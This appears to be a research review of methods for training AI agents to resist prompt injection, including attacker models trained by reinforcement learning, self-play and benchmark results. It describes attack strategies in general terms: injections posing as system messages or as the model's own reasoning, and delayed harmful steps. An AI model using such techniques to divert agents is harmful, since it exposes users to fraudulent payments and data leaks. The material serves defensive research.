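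GPT-5-Mini's improvement is poor evidence about how a small open model would respond to the same tasks. OpenAI's models learn the instruction hierarchy in their normal training, so the extra tasks may have strengthened a rule that GPT-5-Mini already had. Teaching that rule to a model without it could be harder.

Without training tasks that penalise needless refusals, some of the resistance could have been over-defence. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on tests for over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with those tasks included, training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

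Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a web agent based on Qwen3.5-4B in a simulated web. A language model, called a world model, predicts what page will appear after each click, so the developer need not build working websites. The agent first practised ordinary tasks from a generator that was rewarded most for tasks the agent solved about half the time. In a second stage, the agent also faced injections from an attacker that learned alongside it.

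The test has 150 form-filling tasks. The researchers ran it with three versions of the attacker saved during training, and with Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that had no part in training. A judge model checked whether the agent had completed each task. Unlike attack success in AgentDojo, this measure counts any disruption of the user's task as a success for the attacker, whether or not the agent followed the injected instructions.

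| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After ordinary tasks | 79.3% | 54.3% | Not tested |
| After training with attacks | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

The agent made two thirds of its improvement against the training attackers before it had seen any injections. Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained model with about twice as many parameters, completed 57.0% of tasks against the same attackers, almost the same share as the trained agent. Both results suggest that much of the gain comes from being better at filling in forms.

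The improvement against Kimi-K3 would be good evidence of a general rule if it came from learning to resist injections. But Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent against Kimi-K3 at the end of the first stage, so the whole gain could come from ordinary practice. Dividing the completion rate under attack by the rate without attacks crudely corrects for this. Against Kimi-K3, this ratio rose from 31% to 38%, so completion improved proportionally more under attack than without attacks. But this unfamiliar attacker, with one injection per task, still stopped the agent from finishing most of the tasks it could otherwise do.

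The researchers measured resistance to injection only inside the simulation. They also ran the agents from the first stage in a real Chromium browser, but without attacks. The success rate there rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, which is evidence that skill at filling in forms carries over to real software.

The browser runs also give a reason to be careful with the simulated scores. The untrained agent completed 74.9% of tasks in the simulation, as scored by a judge, but only 25.6% in the browser, as scored by an exact check of the submitted form. The world model accepted malformed actions that the browser rejected, and it could display values that the agent had never entered. When adding an injection to a page, it could also remove a button that the task needed, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail.

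### New attackers

*SecAlign* (2024) applied preference training to prompt injection and reported strong security against unseen attacks, including attacks found by optimisation. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined the method. It takes an instruction from one training example and inserts it at a random position in the data of another. The original model writes both answers in each preference pair, one to the clean example and one to the inserted instruction. Varying the position should make it harder for the model to learn the positional shortcut that Li and colleagues found in earlier defences.

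Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) raised it to 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their search used a language model to repeatedly propose variations on earlier attacks, guided by how well each one had worked. Against StruQ, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case they tried, mostly with attacks written to look like system messages. A similar attacker also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained to resist users who ask for harmful material.

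Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They draw on earlier work with image classifiers, which became robust only when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training, and then only to the kinds of attack used. *SecAlign* had already suggested generating new attacks during training as a possible extension of its method.

Meta-SecAlign resisted attack templates alone better than a template combined with text from a trained model. In *Learning to Inject*, a small model trained by reinforcement learning wrote a short string to add to a standard template. The combined attack succeeded in 21.88% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Of the six templates tested without such a string, five never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3.12% of cases.

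This test used only 32 scenarios, so the rates correspond to seven successful attacks in one case and one in the other. Seven successes out of 32 are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 39%. The scenarios were also the hardest in AgentDojo, and the model completed only 37.5% of their user tasks when there was no attack. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the model could not carry out the attacker's task.

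The reported success rates for attacks on Meta-SecAlign range from zero to 96%:

| Attack | Attempts allowed | Test material | Attack success | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | One per template | 32 hard AgentDojo scenarios | 0% to 3.1% | *Learning to Inject* |
| Learned string added to a template | Up to 260 per scenario | The same 32 scenarios | 21.9% | *Learning to Inject* |
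| Search guided by a language model | Up to 800 | AgentDojo | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Attacker trained against the defence | 10 per example | 1,024 text examples | 94.0% | Peng and colleagues |

The gap between 22% and 96% is more likely to come from the resources and the choice of scenarios than from the search method, so it doesn't show that guided search is better than learning a string. According to *Learning to Inject*, the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose attacks, while the learned string came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of 30 tokens. The search also had access to everything the target wrote, which an outsider who plants text in an email usually doesn't have. When the researchers reimplemented the search with the small model, the lower budget and no access to the target's output, it succeeded in 13.9% of banking scenarios against GPT-5-nano, compared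 with 36.6% for their own method.

A defence that survives an automated attack can still have weaknesses that people can find. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. The participants had many more chances as a group, so this does not mean that a typical person beats the search.

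Guo and colleagues had 127 remote workers attack GPT-5-Mini before and after training. Each worker was assigned several combinations of model and task type, and those who beat the same combination shared a bounty, usually $510. Workers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they averaged 52 attempts per assignment against the trained version and 33 against the original. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The attackers were new, but the tasks came from the same 19 types as the training tasks.

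### The same attacks in training, with different results

Training on fixed attacks can produce real resistance, but does not always do so. Peng and colleagues compared preference training, GRPO and token-by-token scoring on one model. All three used the same simple kinds of planted instruction in ordinary text, although the mix was somewhat different for GRPO. The table compares the results for fixed attacks with the earlier figures for a trained attacker.

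The last column below is an estimate. It gives the success rate per try that would produce the ten-try result if attempts were independent.

| Training | At least one of six fixed text attacks succeeds | Fixed attack in AgentDojo | Trained attacker, ten tries on text | Implied rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 26.7% | 97.9% | 32% |
| Preference training | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% | 25% |
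| GRPO | 15.0% | 0.7% | 61.2% | 9% |
| Token-by-token scoring | 1.3% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 0.9% |

The results of preference training, the method behind Meta-SecAlign, fit the familiar-attacks explanation. The training greatly reduced the success of the fixed text attacks, which take the same forms as attacks in the training data. But an attacker that adapted to the model was still almost as successful as before the training, even though the attacker was a small model trained on only 100 examples and limited to ten tries.

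Training with token-by-token scoring used much the same attacks but cut the implied rate per try to about one thirty-fifth of its original value. Familiarity with the attacks does not easily explain this, since it should have given both models about the same protection. How the model learns from an attack seems to matter, as well as which attacks it trains on. A stronger search could still defeat this version, and Peng and colleagues expect that future attacks may do so.

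The AgentDojo column shows that the resistance carried over to a new setting. The researchers trained all three versions only on text examples, without tools, but all three also became much harder to attack when using tools. The reduction varied widely between types of scenario. After training with token-by-token scoring, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of workspace scenarios but 24.8% of Slack scenarios. More than half of the successful attacks came from the 105 Slack scenarios, but the average stays low because workspace makes up 560 of the 949 scenarios. In Slack, the agent's utility under attack also fell, from 72.4% before training to 50.5%.

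GRPO has the lowest attack success in AgentDojo, but token-by-token scoring does far better than GRPO against the trained attacker. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, so these results do not show that a fixed test ranks defences in the wrong order. In AgentDojo, the model used tools, could reason before answering, and had a prompt defence that repeats the user's request. Against the trained attacker, it did text tasks with reasoning turned off. Peng and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on agents with tools, so the 9.0% figure does not estimate how often such an attack would succeed in AgentDojo.

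### A general rule or familiar attacks?

The evidence supports different explanations for different trained agents. The familiar-attacks explanation fits Meta-SecAlign best. It may also fit StruQ, but an attacker that succeeds every time could have overcome a weak general rule as easily as memorised patterns. The general-rule explanation fits GPT-5-Mini better, because training on simple text rules helped with agent tasks and people needed more attempts to defeat the trained model. It also fits Peng and colleagues' token-by-token method, at least on text.

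The results for Qwen3-8B in *ToolHazard* and for the web agent in *AdvSim2Real* are weak evidence for either explanation, since ordinary practice produced most of the measured improvement. Studies of injection training need a comparison agent that does the same amount of practice without attacks. Otherwise, readers may mistake general improvement at the task for learned resistance to attacks. The comparison can also show that injection training helped more than it first appeared. In *ToolHazard*, injection training lowered attack success against Qwen3-4B by about 2 points relative to the untrained model, but by almost 10 relative to ordinary practice.

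The changing attacks in GPT-5-Mini's training may well have helped it succeed where Meta-SecAlign failed, but the models also differ in size and earlier training, and the tests differ in their tasks and attack budgets. Peng and colleagues cite *IH-Challenge* as the source for their GRPO comparison, but they used fixed attacks and a language model as the judge, while Guo and colleagues used changing attacks and exact checks. The 61.2% result therefore does not measure the *IH-Challenge* method.

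Shared benchmark code can also distort the results. Two of the attacks on Meta-SecAlign used AgentDojo's checkers to test whether each draft worked, then counted success on the same scenarios, which tends to raise the measured success rates. In *ToolHazard*, sharing may instead have helped the defence, because the training included AgentDojo's template.

A better test would run the same attack search against an agent before and after training, using tasks and attack strategies absent from training, and record the attack success rate after each query. If the agent had learned to resist only familiar attacks, the two success rates should converge after a few queries. If it had learned a general rule, the rate for the trained agent should stay well below the rate for the original agent until the attacker had made far more queries. Running the search against a third agent, trained on ordinary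 tasks, would separate the effect of resistance to attacks from the effect of greater skill at the tasks.

Guo and colleagues recorded part of such a curve. They reversed the training reward, so that an attacker based on GPT-5 earned a reward each time it made the trained GPT-5-Mini break a rule. Only the attacker kept learning. Its success rate began low and climbed throughout its training, even though GPT-5-Mini had learned to resist attacks on these kinds of tasks. A second model that checked GPT-5-Mini's answers slowed the climb but did not stop it.

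## Training against attackers that also learn

Guo and colleagues' attacker could learn, so it kept getting better at beating GPT-5-Mini, which could not. A developer can use such an attacker in training. The simulated bank, the unpaid bill and both checkers stay the same, but a second language model now writes the text inserted into the bill and earns a reward whenever the agent pays the wrong account.

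A developer can train an agent against a learning attacker in two ways. The first is to freeze the agent, train the attacker against it, store every attack that works, and then train the agent on the collection. The attacker never trains against the resulting agent. The second is self-play, in which both models train at the same time, so the attacker has to find new attacks whenever the agent learns to resist the old ones.

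Both approaches have trouble getting started against a strong agent. Under GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attacks that all fail, just as the agent learns nothing from a group of identical results. Most of the methods below include a way to help the attacker succeed early on.

### Attackers trained against a frozen agent

RL-Hammer and PISmith, which supplied the training attacks for He and colleagues' agents, both began as tools for testing defences. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn an attacker's goal into an injection. Against well-defended targets, almost every attempt failed and the reward stayed near zero. They therefore trained the attacker on an easy target and a defended one together, with partial credit for beating only one. Some tricks that worked on the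 easy model also worked on the defended one, so the attacker could build on them. On 100 InjecAgent test cases, the untrained Llama's attacks never succeeded against GPT-4o or GPT-5. After training, they succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains its attacker without the easy target. The paper reports that when successes are rare, GRPO reinforces the few texts that happened to work, so the attacker's outputs grow more alike and it stops exploring before it finds anything broadly effective. To counter this, PISmith adds a bonus for randomness in word choice, which is largest when attacks rarely work and shrinks to a small base level once the average reward passes a threshold. It also gives extra weight to successful attacks while they are scarce.

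A stronger attacker can provide worse training material. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 385 of AgentDyn's 560 training scenarios (68.75%), while RL-Hammer did so in 187 (33.39%). But in He and colleagues' results for GRPO, the most successful new attack method succeeded in 19 of 40 AgentDojo scenarios (47.5%) against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and in only 11 (27.5%) against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

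If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. In the other three comparisons, which involve Llama or imitation, the results differ by only one or two scenarios. There is too little data to establish that PISmith's attacks make worse training material, but there is also no sign that breaking twice as many training scenarios made the agent safer.

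### Mode collapse

He and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, in which an attack generator settles on a few strategies and repeats them in different words. Rewarding the generator for successful attacks doesn't push it to find new strategies once it has one that works. The agent may then train on thousands of attacks but learn to resist only a few strategies.

Wen and colleagues found that their own attacker model often ended up with one universal pattern, such as placing the same polite sentences before and after any goal. They point out that an attacker could then paste in those sentences without the model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, so a developer might get more variety from several short runs than from one long one.

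They also tried rewarding the attacker for variety, using four automatic measures of how similar its attacks were. The attacker scored well on these measures without changing its strategy. When the reward depended on word overlap, it varied capitalization and phrasing. When the reward depended on similarity of meaning, it put an irrelevant question before the same injection. In that run, a judge model's similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 while the attacks still succeeded in 99% of test cases, and the researchers could tell that the attacks shared one strategy only by reading them.

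To measure strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. An algorithm called sparse dictionary learning looks for 32 basic strategies from which it can rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few strategies for each.
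4. For a new attack, the system retrieves the closest basic strategies, and another language model grades how fully they explain it.

The third step minimises

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + *α*‖Γ‖₁,

where the columns of *X* are the descriptions, the columns of *D* are the basic strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second penalises large mixtures, which pushes most entries of Γ to zero.

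The explainability score is the grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reworded old attack should score close to 1, and an attack that uses an unfamiliar strategy should score close to 0.

He and colleagues built a dictionary for each attacker from everything it had found so far and updated it every 25 training steps. They measured how well the dictionary explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate method that imitates the formatting of a chat. If an attacker keeps finding useful strategies, this score should rise. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, while PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first two updates.

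This is good evidence that the collections lacked whatever makes ChatInject work. It is weaker evidence about their overall variety, because ChatInject is a single family of attacks. He et al. also have not checked the grading model against human judgments.

### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker, called PIPETTE-Red, earns an additional reward for coverage:

*r*_cov = *A*(1 − *E*),

where *A* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *E* is the attack's explainability score. Multiplying by *A* prevents the attacker from earning this reward with nonsense that no known strategy explains. Because the system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, a successful trick that earns 0.9 when it is new might earn 0.05 after the next update. The dictionary also keeps its older entries, so the attacker cannot profit by rotating through strategies it has used before.

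PIPETTE-Red broke 395 of the 560 training scenarios on Qwen3-4B and raised the explainability score to about 0.60. On Llama, it broke 230 scenarios and raised the score to about 0.77. The table compares agents trained on each attacker's collection. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and Llama completed 39.

| Agent and training | Scenarios lost out of 40: RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red | Ordinary tasks completed out of 97: RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
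|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 11 | 19 | 8 | 53 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 48 | 52 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 10 | 11 | 4 | 29 | 25 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 16 | 29 |

The most informative comparison is between PISmith and PIPETTE-Red on Qwen3-4B, because their attack collections were similar. They broke almost the same number of training scenarios and collected 7,132 and 8,299 attacks, respectively. After GRPO, the agent lost 19 scenarios when trained on PISmith's attacks and 8 when trained on PIPETTE-Red's. If the samples were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. PIPETTE-Red's three-scenario advantage over RL-Hammer is much less certain, and RL-Hammer's collection of 4,282 attacks was about half the size of PIPETTE-Red's.

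The coverage reward may not be the only reason PIPETTE-Red's attacks were more varied. PIPETTE-Red trained on 12 scenarios at each step, with six attacks for each, while the other attackers trained on four, with 16 or 32 attacks for each. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red made 3,000 visits to scenarios and the others made 1,000, and this broader practice could also have produced more varied attacks. Training PIPETTE-Red without the coverage reward would separate the two effects, but He and colleagues removed individual components only from the defending agent's training.

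### Why imitation resisted more attacks

Imitation also gave more resistance than GRPO with PIPETTE-Red's attacks. For Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded in one scenario against the version trained by imitation and in eight against the version trained with GRPO. A loss of ability cannot explain this difference, since the two versions completed 57 and 58 ordinary tasks, respectively.

A likelier reason is that the agent can learn from every stored attack through imitation, but with GRPO it learns nothing from an attack until it resists that attack at least once. The stored attacks are known to work on the original model. If the agent fails 95% of its runs against an attack, about 74% of groups of six runs contain only failures, and the agent learns nothing from them. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

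How much imitation training reduces an agent's ability to do ordinary tasks depends on the attacks as well as the method. Qwen3-4B completed 12 fewer ordinary tasks after imitation training with RL-Hammer's attacks, but only three fewer with PIPETTE-Red's. He and colleagues suggest that an imitation-trained agent may learn to stop whenever it reads text phrased as a command. A collection of attacks with few strategies might encourage this rule, but PIPETTE-Red's collection was also the largest, so its size could also explain the difference.

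PIPETTE's own method for training the agent, PIPETTE-Blue, keeps reinforcement learning but gives more detailed feedback. The agent learns to check, before each step, whether the latest content tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. A judge model rewards it for making these checks. In addition, each token the agent writes receives a score,

log[*π*(token | told to ignore the attack) / *π*(token | told to obey it)].

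The score is positive for tokens that become more likely when the model receives an instruction to ignore the attack. Both versions of the instruction quote the attack in the same format, which reduces the format's effect on the score. SecOPD, the token-by-token method of Peng and colleagues, instead compares the agent with a copy whose input omits the attack.

After this training with the same attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 63 ordinary tasks, three more than before any training. Under ChatInject, which He and colleagues ran on 420 scenarios, attack success fell from 46.2% to 3.6% with GRPO alone and to 1.4% with the full method. The full method improved more on GRPO in utility under attack, which rose from 31.9% to 45.5% with GRPO alone and to 58.1% with the full method. Most of the increase from 45.5% to 58.1% came from the checks on incoming content and planned actions.

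The full system also resisted a genetic search that rewrote its attacks over up to 248 attempts per scenario. Against Qwen3.6-27B, the search succeeded in 70% of the 40 scenarios without a defence, 30% with SecOPD and 5% with the full system. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the full system reduced the search's success rate from 92.5% to 10%.

This test has 40 scenarios, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and they are far from independent. He and colleagues picked the ten for each suite in order of injection task, so all ten Slack scenarios share one injection task, as do seven of the ten travel scenarios. The whole set contains only 17 injection tasks. The search used a small, 4-billion-parameter attacker model, so a stronger attacker might do better.

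The separation between training and test is good but incomplete. Besides the shared tools, AgentDyn and AgentDojo have some similar attacker goals, such as transferring money. He and colleagues also placed some of AgentDojo's weaker built-in attacks in AgentDyn tasks to teach both models the required output format, but excluded those attacks from the test.

PIPETTE trains its attacker only once, against the original agent, so the attacker cannot find weaknesses that appear only after the agent is trained. He et al. leave repeated rounds to future work and note that the trained agent may be too hard to beat for a new attacker to start learning.

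### Self-play and the memory of past attackers

Self-play is meant to find those new weaknesses, but it can cycle through the same attacks. Suppose the attacker starts with fake invoices and the agent learns to resist them. The attacker then switches to fake messages from the bank, and as the agent learns to resist those, it forgets how to resist the invoices. The attacker can then return to invoices, and training can continue indefinitely without making the agent safer overall.

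*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, a method designed to prevent this. The agent works on simulated web pages and holds invented personal data, such as passwords. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page to try to make the agent reveal the data. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing its task without a leak and −1 otherwise, which gives the same advantages under GRPO as a reward of *U*(1 − *A*).

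ARLAS keeps every version of the attacker and picks one at random for each of the agent's practice runs. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, since otherwise it could earn rewards for tricks that no longer work. A drawback of picking attackers at random is that by the fifteenth round, the agent faces the newest one in only about one practice run in 15.

On web tasks held out of training, the ARLAS agent leaked data less often than an agent trained only against the latest attacker. The benefit was small on AgentDojo. Attacks against Gemma3 12B succeeded in 6.3% of runs before training and 5.4% after ARLAS training, compared with 6.6% after training only against the latest attacker. For Qwen3 14B, the rate fell from 1.6% before training to 1.4% after ARLAS training.

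Wang and colleagues conclude from the Gemma result that the population of past attackers is critical. But SPAG, a self-play method without such a population, also reached 5.4% on AgentDojo, so the evidence for the population comes mainly from the web tasks. Training on ordinary tasks alone raised attack success to 8.0%, so the attacks appear to contribute more when the result is compared with that training than when it is compared with the model before training.

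*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to agents that read both a screenshot and a text outline of a web page. The attacker changes the page's code, so the same deception appears in both views. A single model plays attacker and agent under different instructions, which halves the memory required.

DMAST begins with imitation. One stage uses reasoning from a model that can see both the clean page and the attacked one. That reasoning focuses on the task and never mentions the attack. PIPETTE takes the opposite approach and trains the agent to look for injections.

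Liu and colleagues trained the agent on small web exercises and tested it on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of more realistic websites. A larger model that had not been trained as an attacker wrote the test attacks. The share of runs in which the agent revealed the data fell from 41.2% to 21.4%. Most of the drop came from self-play, since the rate was still 36.7% after the imitation stages. Reinforcement learning against an automated attacker whose weights never changed lowered the rate to 30.9%, but the standard errors were four to five points, so the difference from self-play could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on exercises held out of training, where there were more runs. The rate there was 10.8% with self-play and 14.6% with the unchanging attacker.

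These agents could barely do the VisualWebArena tasks. Completion without a leak rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, or roughly from six tasks to ten. A security instruction in the prompt, without any training, reduced attack success to 8.2%, but completion fell to 3.1%. Combining the instruction with DMAST gave 7.2% attack success and 8.2% completion.

Both papers also report that the attacks became more varied during self-play. They mostly measure variety by word overlap and similarity of meaning, and RL-Hammer satisfied the same kinds of measures with superficial changes. The attackers in ARLAS and DMAST were not rewarded for diversity, so training did not push them to game these measures, but higher diversity scores could still reflect new wording more than new strategies.

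### One defender or many

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, trains against several defenders, one in each round of self-play. The system discards the runs in which GPT-Red tries out its drafts. Reinforcement learning then updates both models based on how the final attack turns out.

In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against each of two attackers whose weights stayed fixed, one of which could also test and revise its drafts. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended with the highest average resistance on tests held out of training. In these tests, the attack came in a user's message, not in content from a tool. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version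 of the defender, so the attacker does not seem to have been just cycling through the same strategies.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker, as RL-Hammer and PISmith do. The resulting attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse.

In preliminary self-play runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed to a narrow class of strategies even though the defender was also learning. With many defenders that were robust in different ways, the attacker had to look for each one's particular weakness. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks made for one did not always work on the other eight. Those defenders were not learning, so the variety in attacks must have come from the differences between them.

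RL-Hammer also trained on more than one target but still produced universal patterns. The reward may explain the difference from GPT-Red. RL-Hammer's reward is highest when the same text beats both targets, which favours a universal attack. GPT-Red can test a specific defender and tailor its attack to it, so it can benefit from specialising. The evidence on both sides is limited because Wallace and colleagues give no measurements for the single-defender runs.

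OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders. The training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. So GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that was trained against older models.

### How much the learning attacker adds

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, in several ways, and it isolates the contribution of a learning attacker better than any of these experiments. Its tests cover four AgentDojo suites and three from AgentDyn. The adaptive attacker can inject text several times during one task and revise later attempts after seeing the agent's response. The attack figures below are shares of attacked cases, and safe completion means the agent finished the user task without carrying out the injection task.

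| Training | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Safe completion under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Self-play against the latest opponent | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Self-play with past versions of both models | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

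The three kinds of reinforcement learning performed nearly the same against fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, training against a learning opponent lowered attack success by about 3 points compared with training against fixed templates, and adding past versions of the opponent lowered it by another 2. Safe completion rose by about 6 points and then another 2. A quarter of adaptive attacks still succeeded after self-play, but imitation training stopped almost all of those.

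Zhang and colleagues also used the learning attackers in the imitation stage. They had them attack two more capable models, then trained the agent on runs in which those models finished the task safely. With the same two models as teachers and the same amount of data, starting from the self-play agent and collecting the examples under attack from the trained attackers each helped, and doing both worked best. A learning attacker may therefore be as useful for producing good demonstrations as for training the agent directly.

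This recipe avoided the loss of ordinary utility that imitation caused in He and colleagues' experiment. When there was no attack, the model completed 80.5% of tasks after training, compared with 77.9% before. The demonstrations came from stronger models working under attack, whereas He and colleagues used the small model's own actions on clean inputs. A company training the most capable model available has no stronger model to copy, so it may not be able to reproduce the result.

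### What stays the same

Changing only how an attack is delivered can make it much more likely to succeed. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action came after several reasonable steps, but kept the goal, position and target tool the same. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, a separate safeguard. Their own training method searches for such delayed attacks after every update to the agent.

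A learning attacker can explore this kind of variation much more thoroughly than a human with a list of templates. But the environment still sets the user's tasks, the attacker's goals and the tools. PIPETTE-Red can find a new way to get a payment made, but it cannot add a new goal, such as changing the payee on a standing order. In ARLAS and DMAST, the attacker's goal is always to obtain the user's personal data, so an agent's success there is little evidence about whether it would resist attacks that try to make fraudulent payments or delete files.

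The checker can also stay the same when everything else changes. ARLAS and DMAST detect leaks by looking for the user's data in what the agent enters, so an agent that entered a password backwards could escape detection in both training and testing, no matter how inventive the attacker was.

Self-play can make a faulty checker more harmful, because the attacker earns rewards for finding its mistakes. In one of Wallace and colleagues' tasks, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous cases like this as common tricks. A defender trained on many of them could learn to refuse reasonable requests for Chinese, and the same checker would count the refusals as better resistance.

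GPT-Red's training varies much besides the attack text, but that variety comes from OpenAI's supply of ordinary tasks, not from self-play. Even with this variety, the agent gets no practice against an attacker who plants a false invoice in one place and a matching confirmation in another, because the training limits what the attacker may change.

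## What production models show

Most published experiments on training against prompt injection use small open models and a few hundred scenarios. Companies that sell agents train much larger models on many more attacks, so their results are the best guide to what this training achieves in a product. These results are harder to interpret, however, because the same company often chooses the training attacks, the test and the figures to publish.

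*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an early account of this work by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes automated attackers that they ran against successive versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, Gemini reads the user's email, and one message is written to make it send the user's private information to the attacker. The attackers revised their messages based on Gemini's responses. Several added defences worked against fixed attacks but failed once the attackers could adapt to them.

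Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks that these programs had found, teaching it to carry out the user's original request. Attacks succeeded less often and the model lost little of its ordinary ability, but some adaptive attacks still worked. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI group the Gemini work with earlier efforts that either prompted a model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few environments. They built GPT-Red to train on a much wider range of goals and environments.

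### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that helped train it

Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its main models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. Wallace and colleagues ran five tests of GPT-5.6's resistance to injections in tool outputs and files. The table starts with the test most similar to the training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of attacks | The attacks | GPT-Red | Over 50% resisted |
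| One dataset held out from each domain, such as web search | The attacks, tasks and scenarios | GPT-Red | Over 50% resisted |
| Coding agents | The whole domain | GPT-Red | Over 50% resisted |
| Red-teaming in scenarios from a public competition | The attacks and scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks submitted to that competition | The attacks and scenarios | People | 100% resisted |

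The best result among the top three rows was 89%. Results get better further down the table even though the attacks are more novel, probably because they are also easier. The top row contains only attacks that had often beaten a defending model, while the bottom row contains attacks people wrote in late 2025, when the available models were weaker.

Running older models through the same test helps separate novelty from difficulty. Wallace and colleagues ran the competition scenarios on successive models, starting with GPT-5.3, and GPT-Red succeeded less often against each new one. They also found that resistance to the attacks in the top three tests rose during GPT-5.6's training, although the model was not trained on them.

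The coding result is the most informative of these because OpenAI left coding out of GPT-5.6's injection training. The model still learned to resist more than half of the coding attacks, so some of its resistance carried over from other domains. As with the web agent in *AdvSim2Real*, part of the gain may have come from ordinary practice.

GPT-Red wrote the attacks in the first four of the five tests, so those results measure resistance to an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained against. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, though. In the competition scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it couldn't test drafts of its attacks, and better when it could. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better than both GPT-5.5 and the human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would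 not try.

During the red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red could probe GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it had trained only against older models. An attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6, like the one Guo and colleagues trained against GPT-5-Mini, might do better than 4%. But real attackers might do worse, because the exercise left out the protections OpenAI adds around the model in its products.

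The same overlap affects the tests of direct injections, in which the attack comes in a user's or developer's message. Five of the six benchmarks consist of new attacks by GPT-Red, and the sixth is TensorTrust, the password-guarding game. The largest reported gain is on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as a conclusion it has already reached. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

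GPT-Red had discovered this kind of attack during its own training. OpenAI therefore found a serious weakness and largely fixed it, as this training is meant to do. The result is much weaker evidence about kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

The score against human attacks was perfect only after a human check found that the automatic grader had wrongly counted one attack as successful. More importantly, the attacks were static, so the result shows only that a collection of old attacks no longer works.

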